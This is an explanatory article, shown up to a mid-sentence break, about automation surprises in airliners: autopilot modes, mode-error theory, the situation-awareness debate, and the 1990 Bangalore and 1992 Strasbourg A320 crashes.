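# Automation surprises in aviation: when pilots and flight systems hold different pictures of what the aircraft is doing

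## Autopilot modes and how pilots read them

An automation surprise happens when an aircraft's automatic flight system does something its pilots did not expect, or does not do something they were counting on. Often every part is working, but the crew believe the system is following one rule when it is following another. The displays make the difference easy to miss until the aircraft's speed or height begins to look wrong. Dekker (2023), in a human-factors report for the Dutch Safety Board, dates the industry's recognition of the pattern to the early 1990s. At that time, cockpits and other workplaces were adopting automatic systems that had a great deal of authority but gave few outward signs of what they were doing.

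Airlines had good reasons to want these systems. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* describes cockpit automation's effect as largely positive, with far fewer errors from tired pilots and consistent, precise navigation. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000), a training document on approach and landing accidents, advises crews to keep the automation on throughout a normal flight, especially in poor weather or near an unfamiliar airport. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, studied airline crews and reported in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the equipment was reliable and efficient and reduced the physical work of flying. But he also found that it left pilots with more planning, choosing and monitoring to do, and made new and more serious errors possible.

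### The parts of the system

Four systems work together to guide the aircraft. The flight director computes the pitch (nose up or down) and bank (wings tilted left or right) needed to take the aircraft where the crew want it to go, and displays this guidance as bars on the pilot's main flight display. The autopilot follows the guidance by using motors to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine thrust. The flight management system is a computer that stores the planned route and the aircraft's performance data, and it can supply the other systems with successive targets.

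A pilot can follow the guidance bars by hand or engage the autopilot to follow them. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists confusing these two states as a common error, in which a pilot sees correct guidance on the screen and assumes the autopilot is following it.

Crews give the automation instructions in two places. The mode control panel (Airbus calls it the flight control unit) has knobs for setting speed, heading, altitude and vertical speed, and buttons for selecting modes. Each pilot also has a keyboard unit with a small screen for typing the route and its speed and altitude limits into the flight management system. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the panel is for the current phase of flight and the keyboard unit is for the longer plan. Crews often combine them, so an aircraft may follow the programmed route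 across the ground while descending at a rate a pilot has just dialled in.

A mode is a setting that determines what an automatic system controls, which target it pursues and how it responds to an input. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, define a mode more briefly as a system's manner of behaviour. Each component is in only one of its modes at a time, but an aircraft has several components, so its status is the full list of active modes. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, cites a Boeing estimate of about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways a pilot could change altitude.

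### Speed by thrust or speed by pitch

An aircraft gains speed mainly by increasing engine thrust or by lowering its nose, which trades height for speed like a bicycle rolling downhill. Raising the nose gains height but loses speed.

The system needs to control both pitch and thrust to hold two quantities at once, usually airspeed and something vertical, such as an altitude or a rate of descent. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, when the autothrottle keeps thrust at a fixed setting, such as climb power or idle, the autopilot holds the airspeed by adjusting pitch, and the rate of climb or descent is whatever results. When the autopilot is using pitch to hold an altitude, a vertical speed or the glideslope (the radio beam that leads down to the runway), the autothrottle has to hold the airspeed.

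A crew needs to know whether the autopilot or the autothrottle is controlling speed, because it's possible that neither is. Many light aircraft have an autopilot but no autothrottle. The FAA warns that if the pilot of one selects a steeper climb than the engine can sustain, the autopilot will keep raising the nose until the wing stalls, which means it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

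Larger aircraft can get into the same position with part of the automation switched off. BEA (2014), a report by the French accident investigation bureau, describes a descent with the autopilot on and the autothrust off. At 4,000 feet the altitude mode engaged and the aircraft levelled off with its engines still at idle. Idle thrust was too low to maintain speed in level flight, so the aircraft slowed, and the autopilot raised the nose to hold the altitude, as its mode required.

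Pitch trim lets an aircraft hold a nose position without steady pressure on the controls. On large airliners, it usually works by moving the whole horizontal tail surface. The autopilot adjusts the trim automatically, and if a pilot pushes or pulls against an autopilot that is holding altitude, it can trim in the opposite direction.

### One descent, step by step

Pilots read the active modes from the flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations along the top of the main flight display. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's incident report *Operational event involving a Boeing 737, VH-VUR, near Renmark, South Australia* (2015) describes the layout for that aircraft. Three columns show, from left to right, the autothrottle mode, the roll mode (which steers left and right) and the pitch mode. Active modes appear in green. Armed modes, which become active once a certain condition is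 met, appear below in smaller white letters.

In an example from the FAA chapter, a pilot selects a vertical speed and a target altitude, and the display shows the vertical speed mode in green and the altitude mode in white. When the aircraft reaches the target, the altitude mode becomes active and the vertical speed mode switches off, so the pilot does not have to remember to level off.

On an airliner the same manoeuvre also involves the engines. Suppose a Boeing 737 is flying level at 9,000 feet and 240 knots, on a heading from air traffic control, when the controller clears it down to 5,000 feet. The pilot turns the altitude knob on the mode control panel to 5,000. The aircraft stays level because the pilot has set a target altitude but has not yet selected a mode that will take the aircraft there. (In a simulator study, Sarter and Woods saw several pilots stop at this point and then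 wonder why the aircraft had not responded.) The pilot then presses the level change button, marked LVL CHG, and the annunciator shows the following sequence.

| Moment | Autothrottle | Roll | Pitch | Speed held by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 9,000 ft | MCP SPD | HDG SEL | ALT HOLD | Thrust |
| Pilot presses LVL CHG | RETARD | HDG SEL | MCP SPD | Pitch |
| Thrust reaches idle | ARM | HDG SEL | MCP SPD | Pitch |
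| Nearing 5,000 ft | MCP SPD | HDG SEL | ALT ACQ | Thrust |
| Level at 5,000 ft | MCP SPD | HDG SEL | ALT HOLD | Thrust |

HDG SEL (heading select) means that the autopilot is holding the dialled heading, and this mode stays the same throughout. The other two columns change together. RETARD means that the autothrottle is pulling the thrust levers back to idle. Once they reach idle, the autothrottle switches to ARM, and Dekker explains that the pilots can then move the levers by hand without disconnecting it first. Meanwhile, the autopilot lowers the nose just far enough to hold 240 knots.

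Near 5,000 feet, the altitude acquire mode (ALT ACQ) begins to level the aircraft. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, when ALT ACQ engages, the autothrottle automatically switches to MCP SPD, the mode that holds the speed set on the mode control panel. The thrust levers move forward and thrust again controls speed instead of pitch, although the pilot has taken no action since pressing a button 4,000 feet higher.

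In the table, MCP SPD appears in the pitch column during the descent and in the autothrottle column after it. The speed target is 240 knots both times, but changes in pitch hold it during the descent and changes in thrust hold it afterward, so a pilot has to read the column as well as the abbreviation.

The switch near 5,000 feet is an uncommanded mode change, meaning the system makes it by its own rules without a pilot selecting it at that moment. Most such changes are routine and welcome. The system can also change modes as a protection. Sarter and Woods describe how a 737 in vertical speed mode reverts to level change when an excessive rate of climb or descent takes the airspeed out of its target range. The autopilot then uses pitch to hold airspeed, so the rate of climb or descent can change sharply although nobody has touched the controls.

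When the autopilot enters a new mode, the annunciator briefly shows a box around the mode's name. The pilot's inputs can have unexpected effects during a mode change. For example, the FAA notes that changing a setting while the autopilot is capturing an altitude usually cancels the capture, and the aircraft continues through the altitude it was about to hold.

### Following the route or following the dial

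Level change is a short-range mode because it works to a value the pilot has dialled in. Its long-range counterpart, vertical navigation (VNAV), follows the climb, cruise and descent stored in the flight management system, including speed changes. Lateral navigation (LNAV) does the same for the route across the ground. These programmed modes suit long stretches in which the plan is unlikely to change, while dialled modes are quicker when a controller wants a new heading or altitude at once. In heading mode, which is a dialled mode, the autopilot holds the selected heading until the fuel runs out, regardless of the programmed route, according to the FAA.

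In the November 2014 incident near Renmark, a 737 was climbing in VNAV at 280 knots. At about 25,000 feet the captain selected level change, a dialled mode, probably to manage the climb through a layer of turbulence. The crew meant to return to VNAV after a few minutes, but forgot while dealing with sun glare, radio calls and breakfast.

At about 26,500 feet the system switched, as designed, from holding a constant airspeed to holding a constant Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), which was then 0.69. An aircraft climbing at a constant Mach number gradually loses airspeed, and this one continued to 39,000 feet. By the time the crew noticed, their airspeed had dropped to about 216 knots, at the edge of the amber band that marks reduced room to manoeuvre. It fell to about 211 knots before they recovered it. The ATSB calculated that in VNAV the aircraft would have held 280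 knots to about 32,000 feet and then Mach 0.77.

The annunciator was correct throughout the climb. The autothrottle column would have read N1, for a fixed engine setting, in either mode, but the pitch column showed MCP SPD, where VNAV would have produced VNAV SPD. The window on the mode control panel also showed a speed, which would have been blank in VNAV. Neither pilot took in these indications during the roughly nine minutes they were visible.

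ATSB's *Operational event involving a Boeing 737, VH-VUZ, near Launceston, Tasmania* (2014) describes an earlier case at the same airline. During a climb in January 2013, another crew left their 737 in level change, and the speed fell to 201 knots, about 6 knots below the minimum for normal manoeuvring. The airline responded by requiring pilots to announce changes on the annunciator. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover a change that fails to happen. Near Renmark, the aircraft never made the necessary return to VNAV, so the pilots had no such change to announce.

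### Surprise, mode error and mode awareness

Definitions of automation surprise vary a little. Dekker's covers cases in which the automation does something that the crew did not expect and had not just triggered with an input. Inaction should count too, because it can surprise a crew as much as an unexpected dive. One of the airline pilots who wrote to Sarter and Woods described a 737 that flew level past the point where its programmed descent should have begun, because the crew had not updated the cruise altitude in the flight management system.

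A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the mode that is active. The idea comes from research on simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until someone pressed a key, so users could go wrong only by acting. Because an aircraft can fly long sequences by itself, its crew can also go wrong by failing to step in, and Sarter and Woods therefore added errors of omission. The crew near Renmark made this kind of error when they left the speed alone, as they should have in VNAV, while the aircraft was in level change.

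Mode awareness is the ability to track which modes are active and anticipate what the automation will do next. Anticipating is harder. A pilot who correctly reads ARM and MCP SPD during a descent still has to know that the thrust levers will move forward near the target altitude, but not if the autothrottle is off. The annunciator shows only the names of the modes, so this knowledge comes from the pilot's mental model, or beliefs about how the system works.

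Wiener found that pilots on highly automated flight decks most often asked three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Pilots can partly answer the first from the active modes and the third from the armed modes. To answer the second, they must combine the annunciator with the dialled targets, the programmed route and what they remember of the rules. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" The annunciator is little help with this one, because it keeps no record of the previous mode once the box around the new mode has gone.

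## Theories of why pilots lose track of the automation

In 1981, Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, described mode error as one of the basic kinds of mistaken action. In Sarter and Woods's summary of his later account, a designer who wants people to make more mistakes should change the rules so that the same thing works differently in different modes.

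The effect of turning the speed knob on a Boeing 737 depends on the automation mode. In level flight, thrust controls the speed, so selecting a lower speed moves the thrust levers back. In a level change descent, pitch controls the speed, so selecting a lower speed raises the nose and makes the descent shallower. The aircraft slows down in both cases, but a pilot who has mistaken the mode may end up higher than planned.

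### Three wrong beliefs

A little notation helps to separate the ways in which a pilot can go wrong. The effect of an action depends on the mode:

*effect* = *E*(*m*, *a*)

In a mode error, the pilot chooses an action that suits one mode while another is active, and the action has the effect it produces in the active mode.

For a simple device that is enough, because the mode changes only when the user changes it. An airliner needs another line:

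*next mode* = *T*(*m*, *a*, *x*, *s*)

*T* stands for the rules that govern mode changes, *x* for the state of the aircraft (its height, speed and so on) and *s* for the sensor data. The computers get information about *x* only through *s*, but the notation includes both because the sensor data can differ from the aircraft's actual state.

A pilot can be wrong about *m*, about *T* or about *s*. The crew near Renmark were wrong about *m*.

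A pilot who has read the mode correctly can still be surprised if they misunderstand the rules the automation follows. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked airline pilots about a climb in which a controller issues a new altitude just as the annunciator starts to flash the altitude acquire mode. The new altitude is below the aircraft, and when the pilot dials it in, the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. To predict this, the pilot has to know what the system does with a new target at that moment.

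A pilot can also know the mode and the rules but be wrong about the data the automation is using. Some modes take the aircraft's height from the captain's radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground with radio waves. If that altimeter is faulty, the first officer may see a correct height on their own display and still fail to foresee the next mode change. The annunciator does not show where the data come from.

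Degani and colleagues divide mode problems differently, into misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and not foreseeing what the next change will do. Their list covers the mode and the rules but has no separate category for the data. Mauro and colleagues include the data. They want pilots to learn, for each mode, what it controls, what information it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target.

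Their results suggest that many pilots lack this knowledge. They asked 202 pilots to explain five puzzling events and could use 178 of the questionnaires. In one event, the aircraft turned too sharply towards the localizer (the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline) and flew through it. About 83% of the pilots who considered this event gave explanations that were all acceptable. A pilot flying by hand could overshoot for the same reasons. The share was 49% for the altitude capture, which has no counterpart in manual flying. It fell to 21% for a programmed descent that missed its altitude limits because of calculations that the flight management system does not show.

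Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted who did well. The pilots answered on paper, without displays, so the study could test what they believed about the rules and the data but not whether they would have noticed the mode in flight.

### When the system changes mode by itself

Sarter and Woods argued in 1993 that the original idea of mode error was too narrow for new aircraft. Early automatic systems had few modes, showed them in one place and changed them only when the operator asked, and operators usually discovered their mistakes quickly. By the early 1990s, mode indications were spread over several displays, and the system also changed modes without a command from the pilots. Either pilot could also enter a command without the other's consent, so each had to keep track of the other's inputs as well as the machine's behaviour.

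In the notation, *a* can stand for no action, in which case *E* still produces an effect and *T* may produce a new mode. Pilots can therefore make errors of omission as well as errors of commission. The effect of an omission may not appear for a long time, and by then the pilot has no recent action to connect it with.

Sarter and Woods named two causes, "buggy" mental models and opaque indications, and traced both to design. Designers had not anticipated how much pilots would need to know, or given them ways to acquire that knowledge and keep it usable. They also had not helped pilots follow what the automation had been doing and what it would do next. An indication can be opaque even when it is correct and in plain view, because the pilot has to work out what the aircraft is about to do from a few abbreviations and numbers.

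Incomplete mental models and gaps in monitoring make each other worse. An aircraft's behaviour changes slowly during much of a flight, so pilots do not watch the annunciator continuously. They look when they expect a change, and those expectations come from their mental model of the automation. If the model leaves out a mode change, the pilot has no reason to look when it happens.

Poor indications, in turn, allow a faulty mental model to persist. Pilots correct their beliefs by comparing what they predicted with what the system did, and they cannot do this if the difference is hard to see. Automation that works well on routine flights adds to the problem because it seldom exposes pilots to the unusual conditions in which their model would fail.

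Teaching pilots more facts about the automation may not be enough to keep them from losing track of it. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, some pilots could explain the relevant modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

### Too much automation or too little feedback

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), written for the Royal Society and published in its journal in 1990, blames automation that works without keeping the crew informed. It rejects the simplest diagnosis, that aircraft have too much automation.

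One of the paper's examples comes from a report a captain filed with NASA in 1987. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot when the second officer noticed that the fuel in one tank was falling, although all three engines were supposed to be drawing from a different tank. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing from the cabin, and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for the growing imbalance without alerting the crew.

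Norman asked readers to imagine the same flight with the first officer at the controls. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have started looking for the reason. The autopilot made the same corrections without reporting them.

Norman cited the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod to show that the problem could arise without automation. The captain, who was also president of the airline, became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer did not notice, because this captain rarely answered callouts. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

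The Cape Cod case supports Norman's point about feedback but weakens the comparison between an autopilot and a human pilot. A first officer keeps the captain informed only if the two are in the habit of talking, and a silent colleague can be as hard to monitor as an autopilot.

Feedback in Norman's sense has to reach the crew, and information that is merely available may never reach a busy one. The crew with the fuel leak could have seen the control wheel turning at any time. When Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident. The annunciator near Renmark was likewise available to the crew, but they could still fail to notice it.

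Norman argued that designers leave out feedback because the automation does not need it. An engineer building a device to keep the wings level has finished once it does so. The crew need to know how hard the device is working only because it may reach its limit. Norman thought a competent programmer could easily write a warning for a known problem like this. However, a system that could detect any developing problem and report it without becoming a nuisance was beyond the engineering of 1989. Norman therefore described the automation of the time as having an awkward middle level of intelligence, and concluded that designers should make it either simpler or more capable.

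The fuel leak involved no mode error. The autopilot was doing what the crew had asked, but they had no sense of how much correction this required. Norman's argument therefore applies to more than modes, but it does not address every problem with them. Better feedback can make a mode change hard to miss, but the pilot still needs to know what the new mode implies, which becomes harder as the rules multiply. For this reason, Sarter and Woods also recommended reducing the number and complexity of modes.

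### What the aircraft does not know about the crew

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, treated a surprise as a breakdown in coordination between pilots and automation, rather than blaming one or the other. It begins with a miscommunication or misjudgement, often a mode error or a mode change the crew did not ask for, and leaves the crew with a mistaken idea of what the system is set up to do. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew's mental model has gaps and feedback is weak.

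According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover the mistake when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through its target altitude, and seldom from the displays. By then, they have already lost some of the time in which they could have recovered.

"Miscommunication" is partly a metaphor, but it describes some errors well. As the previous section mentioned, some pilots dialled in a new altitude and then waited for the aircraft to go there. Sarter and Woods attribute this to the pilots treating the automation like another member of the crew. A human colleague who hears a new altitude understands that the aircraft should go to it and has a fair idea of how, but with the autopilot, the pilot must also select a mode.

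Mode awareness concerns only what the pilot knows about the machine, while a shared representation also requires the machine's representation of the situation and the goal to match the pilot's, at least closely enough for the pilot to direct and correct the machine.

Research on meaningful human control includes a similar demand. Meaningful human control requires that an automated system respond to relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to people who understand it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties that a system should have to meet this requirement. One is that the humans and the AI agents have "mutually compatible representations" of the combined system and its context. These representations can be compatible without being identical, since a pilot doesn't need to know every line of the software and the software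 doesn't need information about why the passengers are travelling.

By this standard, an airliner's automation has a very thin picture of its crew. It stores the selected modes, the dialled targets and the programmed route, but little or nothing about what the crew are trying to achieve. Near Renmark, the aircraft held the crew's selection of level change but nothing that corresponded to their plan to go back to VNAV. It therefore had no basis for a reminder. (A human colleague would have had one, although in this case both pilots forgot.)

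It is difficult to give the automation a fuller picture. Sarter and Woods considered systems that block or question an input that doesn't match what the pilot wants. Such a system would have to infer the pilot's intention and have enough information about the circumstances to judge the input. Otherwise it would question almost every input, often when the pilot is busiest.

Shared representation is a standard for design. It doesn't by itself explain why a particular crew went wrong, or establish how much agreement is enough. It is useful in practice because it adds the crew's goal to the things an investigator checks. After comparing the crew's beliefs about the mode, the rules and the data with the facts, the investigator can ask whether anything in the aircraft corresponded to what the crew wanted.

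### The charge of folk psychology

Accident reports and textbooks often say that a crew "lost mode awareness" or, more broadly, lost situation awareness, meaning they no longer understood what was happening around them and what would happen next. Researchers have argued for three decades about whether these phrases explain anything.

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the term as a description of something worth studying but warned against treating it as a cause. The reasoning can become circular, with an investigator inferring the loss of awareness from the crew's error and then using it to explain the error.

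The main example of a folk model in Dekker and Hollnagel's *Human factors and folk models* (2004) is complacency, the idea that reliable automation makes people careless. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into parts that researchers can measure. They added that nobody can prove these models wrong, and that people readily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to what people do.

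In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They cited many experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and can be refuted. If awareness is distinct from performance, a study can find that it fails to predict performance, which would be impossible with a circular concept.

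The dispute continues. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human Factors*, wrote that scores on awareness tests correlate only moderately with task performance after allowing for researchers' tendency to report their better results. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human Factors and Ergonomics*, answered that the 2008 reply had "thoroughly debunked" the folk-model critique. They cited a 243-study review by Mica Endsley, who devised one of the best-known awareness tests. Awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies that used objective measures, with an average correlation of 0.46.

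A correlation of 0.46 between awareness and performance corresponds to about a fifth of the variation in performance. This is enough to show that awareness is more than an empty label, though most of the variation is left to other factors. The correlation also comes from studies that measured awareness separately from performance. Flach's warning still applies to an investigator who infers lost awareness from the wreckage, because the investigator has made no such measurement and the studies therefore don't support the inference.

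Dekker and Hollnagel's demand for smaller, measurable parts is easier to meet for mode awareness than for situation awareness in general. The active mode is recorded, and a researcher can ask a pilot to name it and predict what will happen next. But Dekker and Hollnagel go too far in suggesting that researchers turn away from states of mind. Without some account of what the pilots believed, it is hard to explain why an action that looks senseless from outside seemed right to them.

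### Two models of surprise

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) tried to settle part of the dispute by using data to compare two models that other researchers had proposed.

Raja Parasuraman, who co-wrote the 2008 reply, published the normative model with Dietrich Manzey in 2010. It begins with operators who trust automation too much. As long as nothing contradicts that trust, they check the system less carefully and lose track of the situation. The model is normative because it compares people's attention with an optimum.

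In the sensemaking model that Rankin, Woltjer and Field published in 2016, people interpret what they see through a frame, which is their current understanding of events. They fit new observations into the frame until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore, and they are surprised when they notice it.

De Boer and Dekker drew different predictions from the models and compared them with a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands, 180 of whom described a recent surprise.

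| Question | Normative model | Sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the pilot's trust fall? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change; 9% in the upper half of the scale |
| Who or what revealed the surprise? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot's own observation | 89% the pilot; 7% an alert; 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, lost awareness | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% system malfunction; 21% too much trust; 14% lost awareness |

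De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking model fitted well on all three points. The answers about trust and discovery favour that model, but not very strongly. Under the normative model, trust may fall considerably after one contradiction, but it doesn't have to. A survey of surprises can also include only those that somebody noticed, so it misses pilots who trusted the automation and never found out that they were wrong.

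The answers about causes are even weaker evidence. Pilots could give several causes, and the most common was a malfunction, which neither model predicts. De Boer and Dekker counted these answers as misunderstandings of the system because, they reasoned, certified aircraft systems rarely fail. They may well be right about most cases, but the pilots did not report misunderstanding the system. This reinterpretation is especially awkward for Dekker, who had criticized folk models as immune to contrary evidence.

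The paper also makes excessive trust look rarer than it was. Its 12% figure is a share of the 315 causes that pilots listed, whereas the 63% for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, excessive trust comes to 21%. The paper gives 19% for lack of knowledge, and if that is also a share of events, pilots mentioned the two causes about equally often.

The models are also more compatible than the survey makes them look. Trust can affect whether a pilot checks the annunciator, while the pilot's frame affects how the pilot interprets it. A crew may go wrong in both ways on the same flight. The sensemaking model is the better starting point for an investigation because it leads investigators to ask why the crew's picture seemed reasonable to them. But it also relies on mental models, so it needs independent evidence too.

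Despite this argument, researchers can still use the term "mode awareness" for something they measure, provided they measure it before they know how the flight turned out. Investigators who use it to explain an accident need evidence of what the crew believed, such as their recorded conversation, and need to say which belief was wrong. Saying that the crew near Renmark lost mode awareness adds little to the fact that they let the speed fall. It is more useful to know that they planned to return to VNAV, forgot, and had only a pitch-mode label and a lit speed window to remind them, because an airline or a manufacturer can do something about that.

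## Accidents in which the flight system took an input differently

Three fatal accidents between 1990 and 1995 began when a pilot turned a knob or typed a letter, the flight system accepted the entry as valid, and the aircraft did something the crew had not intended. Official investigators had flight data and cockpit conversations to help them work out which belief was wrong, but in two of the three cases the recorders did not store the entry itself, so part of the explanation is inference.

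### Bangalore, 1990: a rate or an altitude

On 14 February 1990, Indian Airlines Flight 605, an Airbus A320 from Bombay, was approaching Bangalore in clear weather. According to the FAA's accident account, *Airbus A320-231*, the pilot flying was on the first of ten route checks needed to qualify as a captain. A check pilot sat in the right-hand seat.

The aircraft was descending in vertical speed mode, with the autothrust holding the speed. Earlier, the crew had set an altitude close to 3,300 feet, the lowest they could descend to without seeing the runway. About 38 seconds before the aircraft first hit the ground, the altitude capture mode engaged to level it off there. The crew could see the runway and wanted to keep descending, so the pilot flying asked the check pilot for a vertical speed of 700 feet per minute.

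Bhat (1990), the High Court judge who led the inquiry, reported in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* that the autothrust stopped holding the speed about a second after the request. Within another ten seconds, the aircraft was in open descent, less than 400 feet above the ground, with its engines at idle.

Open descent, the Airbus counterpart of level change on a Boeing 737, keeps the engines at idle. Crews routinely use it to descend from cruising altitude, but an aircraft on final approach needs some thrust to follow a shallow path at low speed.

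A pilot normally puts an A320 into open descent by dialling a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. During an altitude capture, dialling a lower altitude is enough to make the system drop the capture and start an open descent to the new target. In vertical speed mode, the same turn of the knob would only change the altitude at which the aircraft later levels off.

The system can also enter open descent as a protection, for example if the aircraft is descending in vertical speed mode and exceeds the speed limit for its flaps by 4 knots. This example comes from the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), from the French investigation of a later A320 crash.

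In its published decision on the inquiry, the Indian government thought the most probable explanation was an entry made during the altitude capture. The altitude and vertical speed knobs are close together. The check pilot, asked for 700 feet per minute, probably turned the wrong one and set an altitude of 700 feet. The ground near Bangalore is about 2,900 feet above sea level, so this target was some 2,000 feet underground. In open descent the engines stay at idle until the aircraft nears the selected altitude, and it could not reach this one.

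With the engines at idle, the aircraft could keep its speed only by lowering its nose, which would have brought it down short of the runway. The pilot flying eventually pulled the nose up to slow the descent. Neither the pilot nor the automation was now holding the speed, and it fell from 132 to 106 knots in 26 seconds.

The main flight display showed the open descent mode correctly, in the usual green. Bhat found that no warning sounds when the autothrust brings the engines to idle on approach. On an A320 the thrust levers stay still while the autothrust changes the thrust, so the pilots could not see or feel the reduction in the levers and had to read it from the engine display. The falling speed was easier to see, and Bhat called the A320's low-speed display excellent, but nothing on the voice recording suggests that either pilot was watching it.

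The check pilot discovered the mode and told the other pilot, "you are descending on idle/open descent aa, all this time". The crew then turned to the flight directors. Switching both off would have made the autothrust hold the speed again, but one apparently stayed on. Bhat concluded that the crew could still have prevented the crash by pushing the thrust levers fully forward nine seconds before the first impact. Instead, they spent the time looking for the cause. The aircraft came down on a golf course about 2,300 feet short of the runway, and 92 of the 146 people aboard died.

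The open descent and the idle thrust are well established, but the reason for the mode change is less certain. The flight recorder did not store the selected altitude or the settings on the flight control unit, and Bhat formally concluded that the cause of the mode change could not be identified. He also discussed the wrong-knob explanation and a variant in which the check pilot reached for the altitude knob on purpose. In that variant, the check pilot may have started to set 6,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned approach, as the standard procedure required, but dialled the number he had just heard.

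Both versions fit the timing and the check pilot's evident surprise. The government pointed out that setting 6,000 feet would also have prevented the accident, because an A320 cannot enter open descent when the selected altitude is above the aircraft. Airbus later modified the A320 so that the autothrust returns to holding speed if the aircraft gets too slow on final approach.

### Strasbourg, 1992: 3.3 or 33

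On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The captain had planned to approach one end of the runway using radio beams that give both direction and height, then circle to land from the other end. When the controller warned of a delay, the captain instead chose an approach to runway 05 that used a radio beacon for direction and distance and required the crew to manage the descent. The captain correctly converted the 5.5% slope on the chart to 3.3 degrees.

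An A320 pilot can specify a path as a heading and vertical speed (HDG-V/S) or as a track over the ground and flight path angle (TRK-FPA). A button in the middle of the flight control unit switches between the two.

A single knob, some distance to the right, set either the vertical speed or the angle, and both appeared in the same window. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so 3,300 feet per minute appeared as 33, while an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as 3.3. The numerals were three times as large as the letters that identified the mode. Each click of the knob added 0.1 degrees in one mode and 100 feet per minute in the other, so 33 clicks from zero would produce either setting.

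The difference in the aircraft's path was large. For a given angle,

*vertical speed* = *ground speed* × tan(*angle*)

The investigators used a ground speed of 170 knots, or about 17,200 feet per minute. At that speed, a 3.3-degree path (tangent 0.058) gives a descent of roughly 990 feet per minute. At a slower final approach speed of 140 knots, the rate would be a little over 800 feet per minute, close to the figure the investigators treated as normal. Descending at 3,300 feet per minute at 170 knots requires an angle of almost 11 degrees (tangent 0.19), more than three times as steep as the path the captain had briefed.

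The descent began at the correct point, 11.2 nautical miles from the beacon, and lasted 58 seconds. Both pilots were concentrating on the aircraft's lateral position, because it had turned too tightly and had not yet lined up with the runway. Air Inter's standard procedure was to select TRK-FPA before this turn. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism suggested that the captain may have put this off because the controller was giving headings, which are easier to follow in HDG-V/S.

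Several displays could have revealed the error. The flight mode annunciator showed the active mode, with a box around it for the first ten seconds. The main flight display repeated the selected heading, speed and altitude, but not the selected vertical speed or angle. To check that number, the pilots had to look back at the window where 33 and 3.3 were easily confused. The vertical speed pointer reached the end of its scale at 2,000 feet per minute. Beyond that, the only signs of the excess were two digits and a change of colour to amber, which had both been visible for about 40 seconds when the aircraft crashed.

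The flight director bars were reassuringly centred, because the aircraft was following the selected path accurately. In TRK-FPA mode a different symbol would have replaced the bars, but pilots need practice to recognise the mode from the symbol. The captain had about 160 hours on the A320 and the first officer about 60.

The steep descent was increasing the aircraft's speed. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed the increase and extended the airbrakes without asking what was causing it. Twelve seconds later, the captain said they would have to watch that it didn't descend, although the investigators could not be sure that "it" meant the aircraft. The first officer then reported their progress towards the centreline, and the crew's attention returned to the turn.

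Neither pilot noticed the mismatch, and the autopilot was still on when the aircraft hit a wooded mountainside at 2,620 feet. It should have been at about 4,300 feet at that point, according to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary by the RVS research group at Bielefeld University. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people aboard.

The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain. In a simulation, the alarm sounded 18 seconds before impact. An average crew would have needed about 13 seconds to react and stop the descent, but the investigators declined to conclude that this crew would have stopped it in time. Other crews had ignored such alarms because they were convinced their height was correct.

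Neither recorder had stored the mode, so the investigators simulated the descent in both modes and compared the results with the recorded flight. Even at 9.9 degrees, the steepest angle the window could show, the simulated aircraft reached a descent rate of only about 3,050 feet per minute. The real autopilot also began to ease the nose up at a point that matched a selected vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute. The investigators concluded that the aircraft was almost certainly in HDG-V/S.

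They were less sure how this came about, and kept three explanations:

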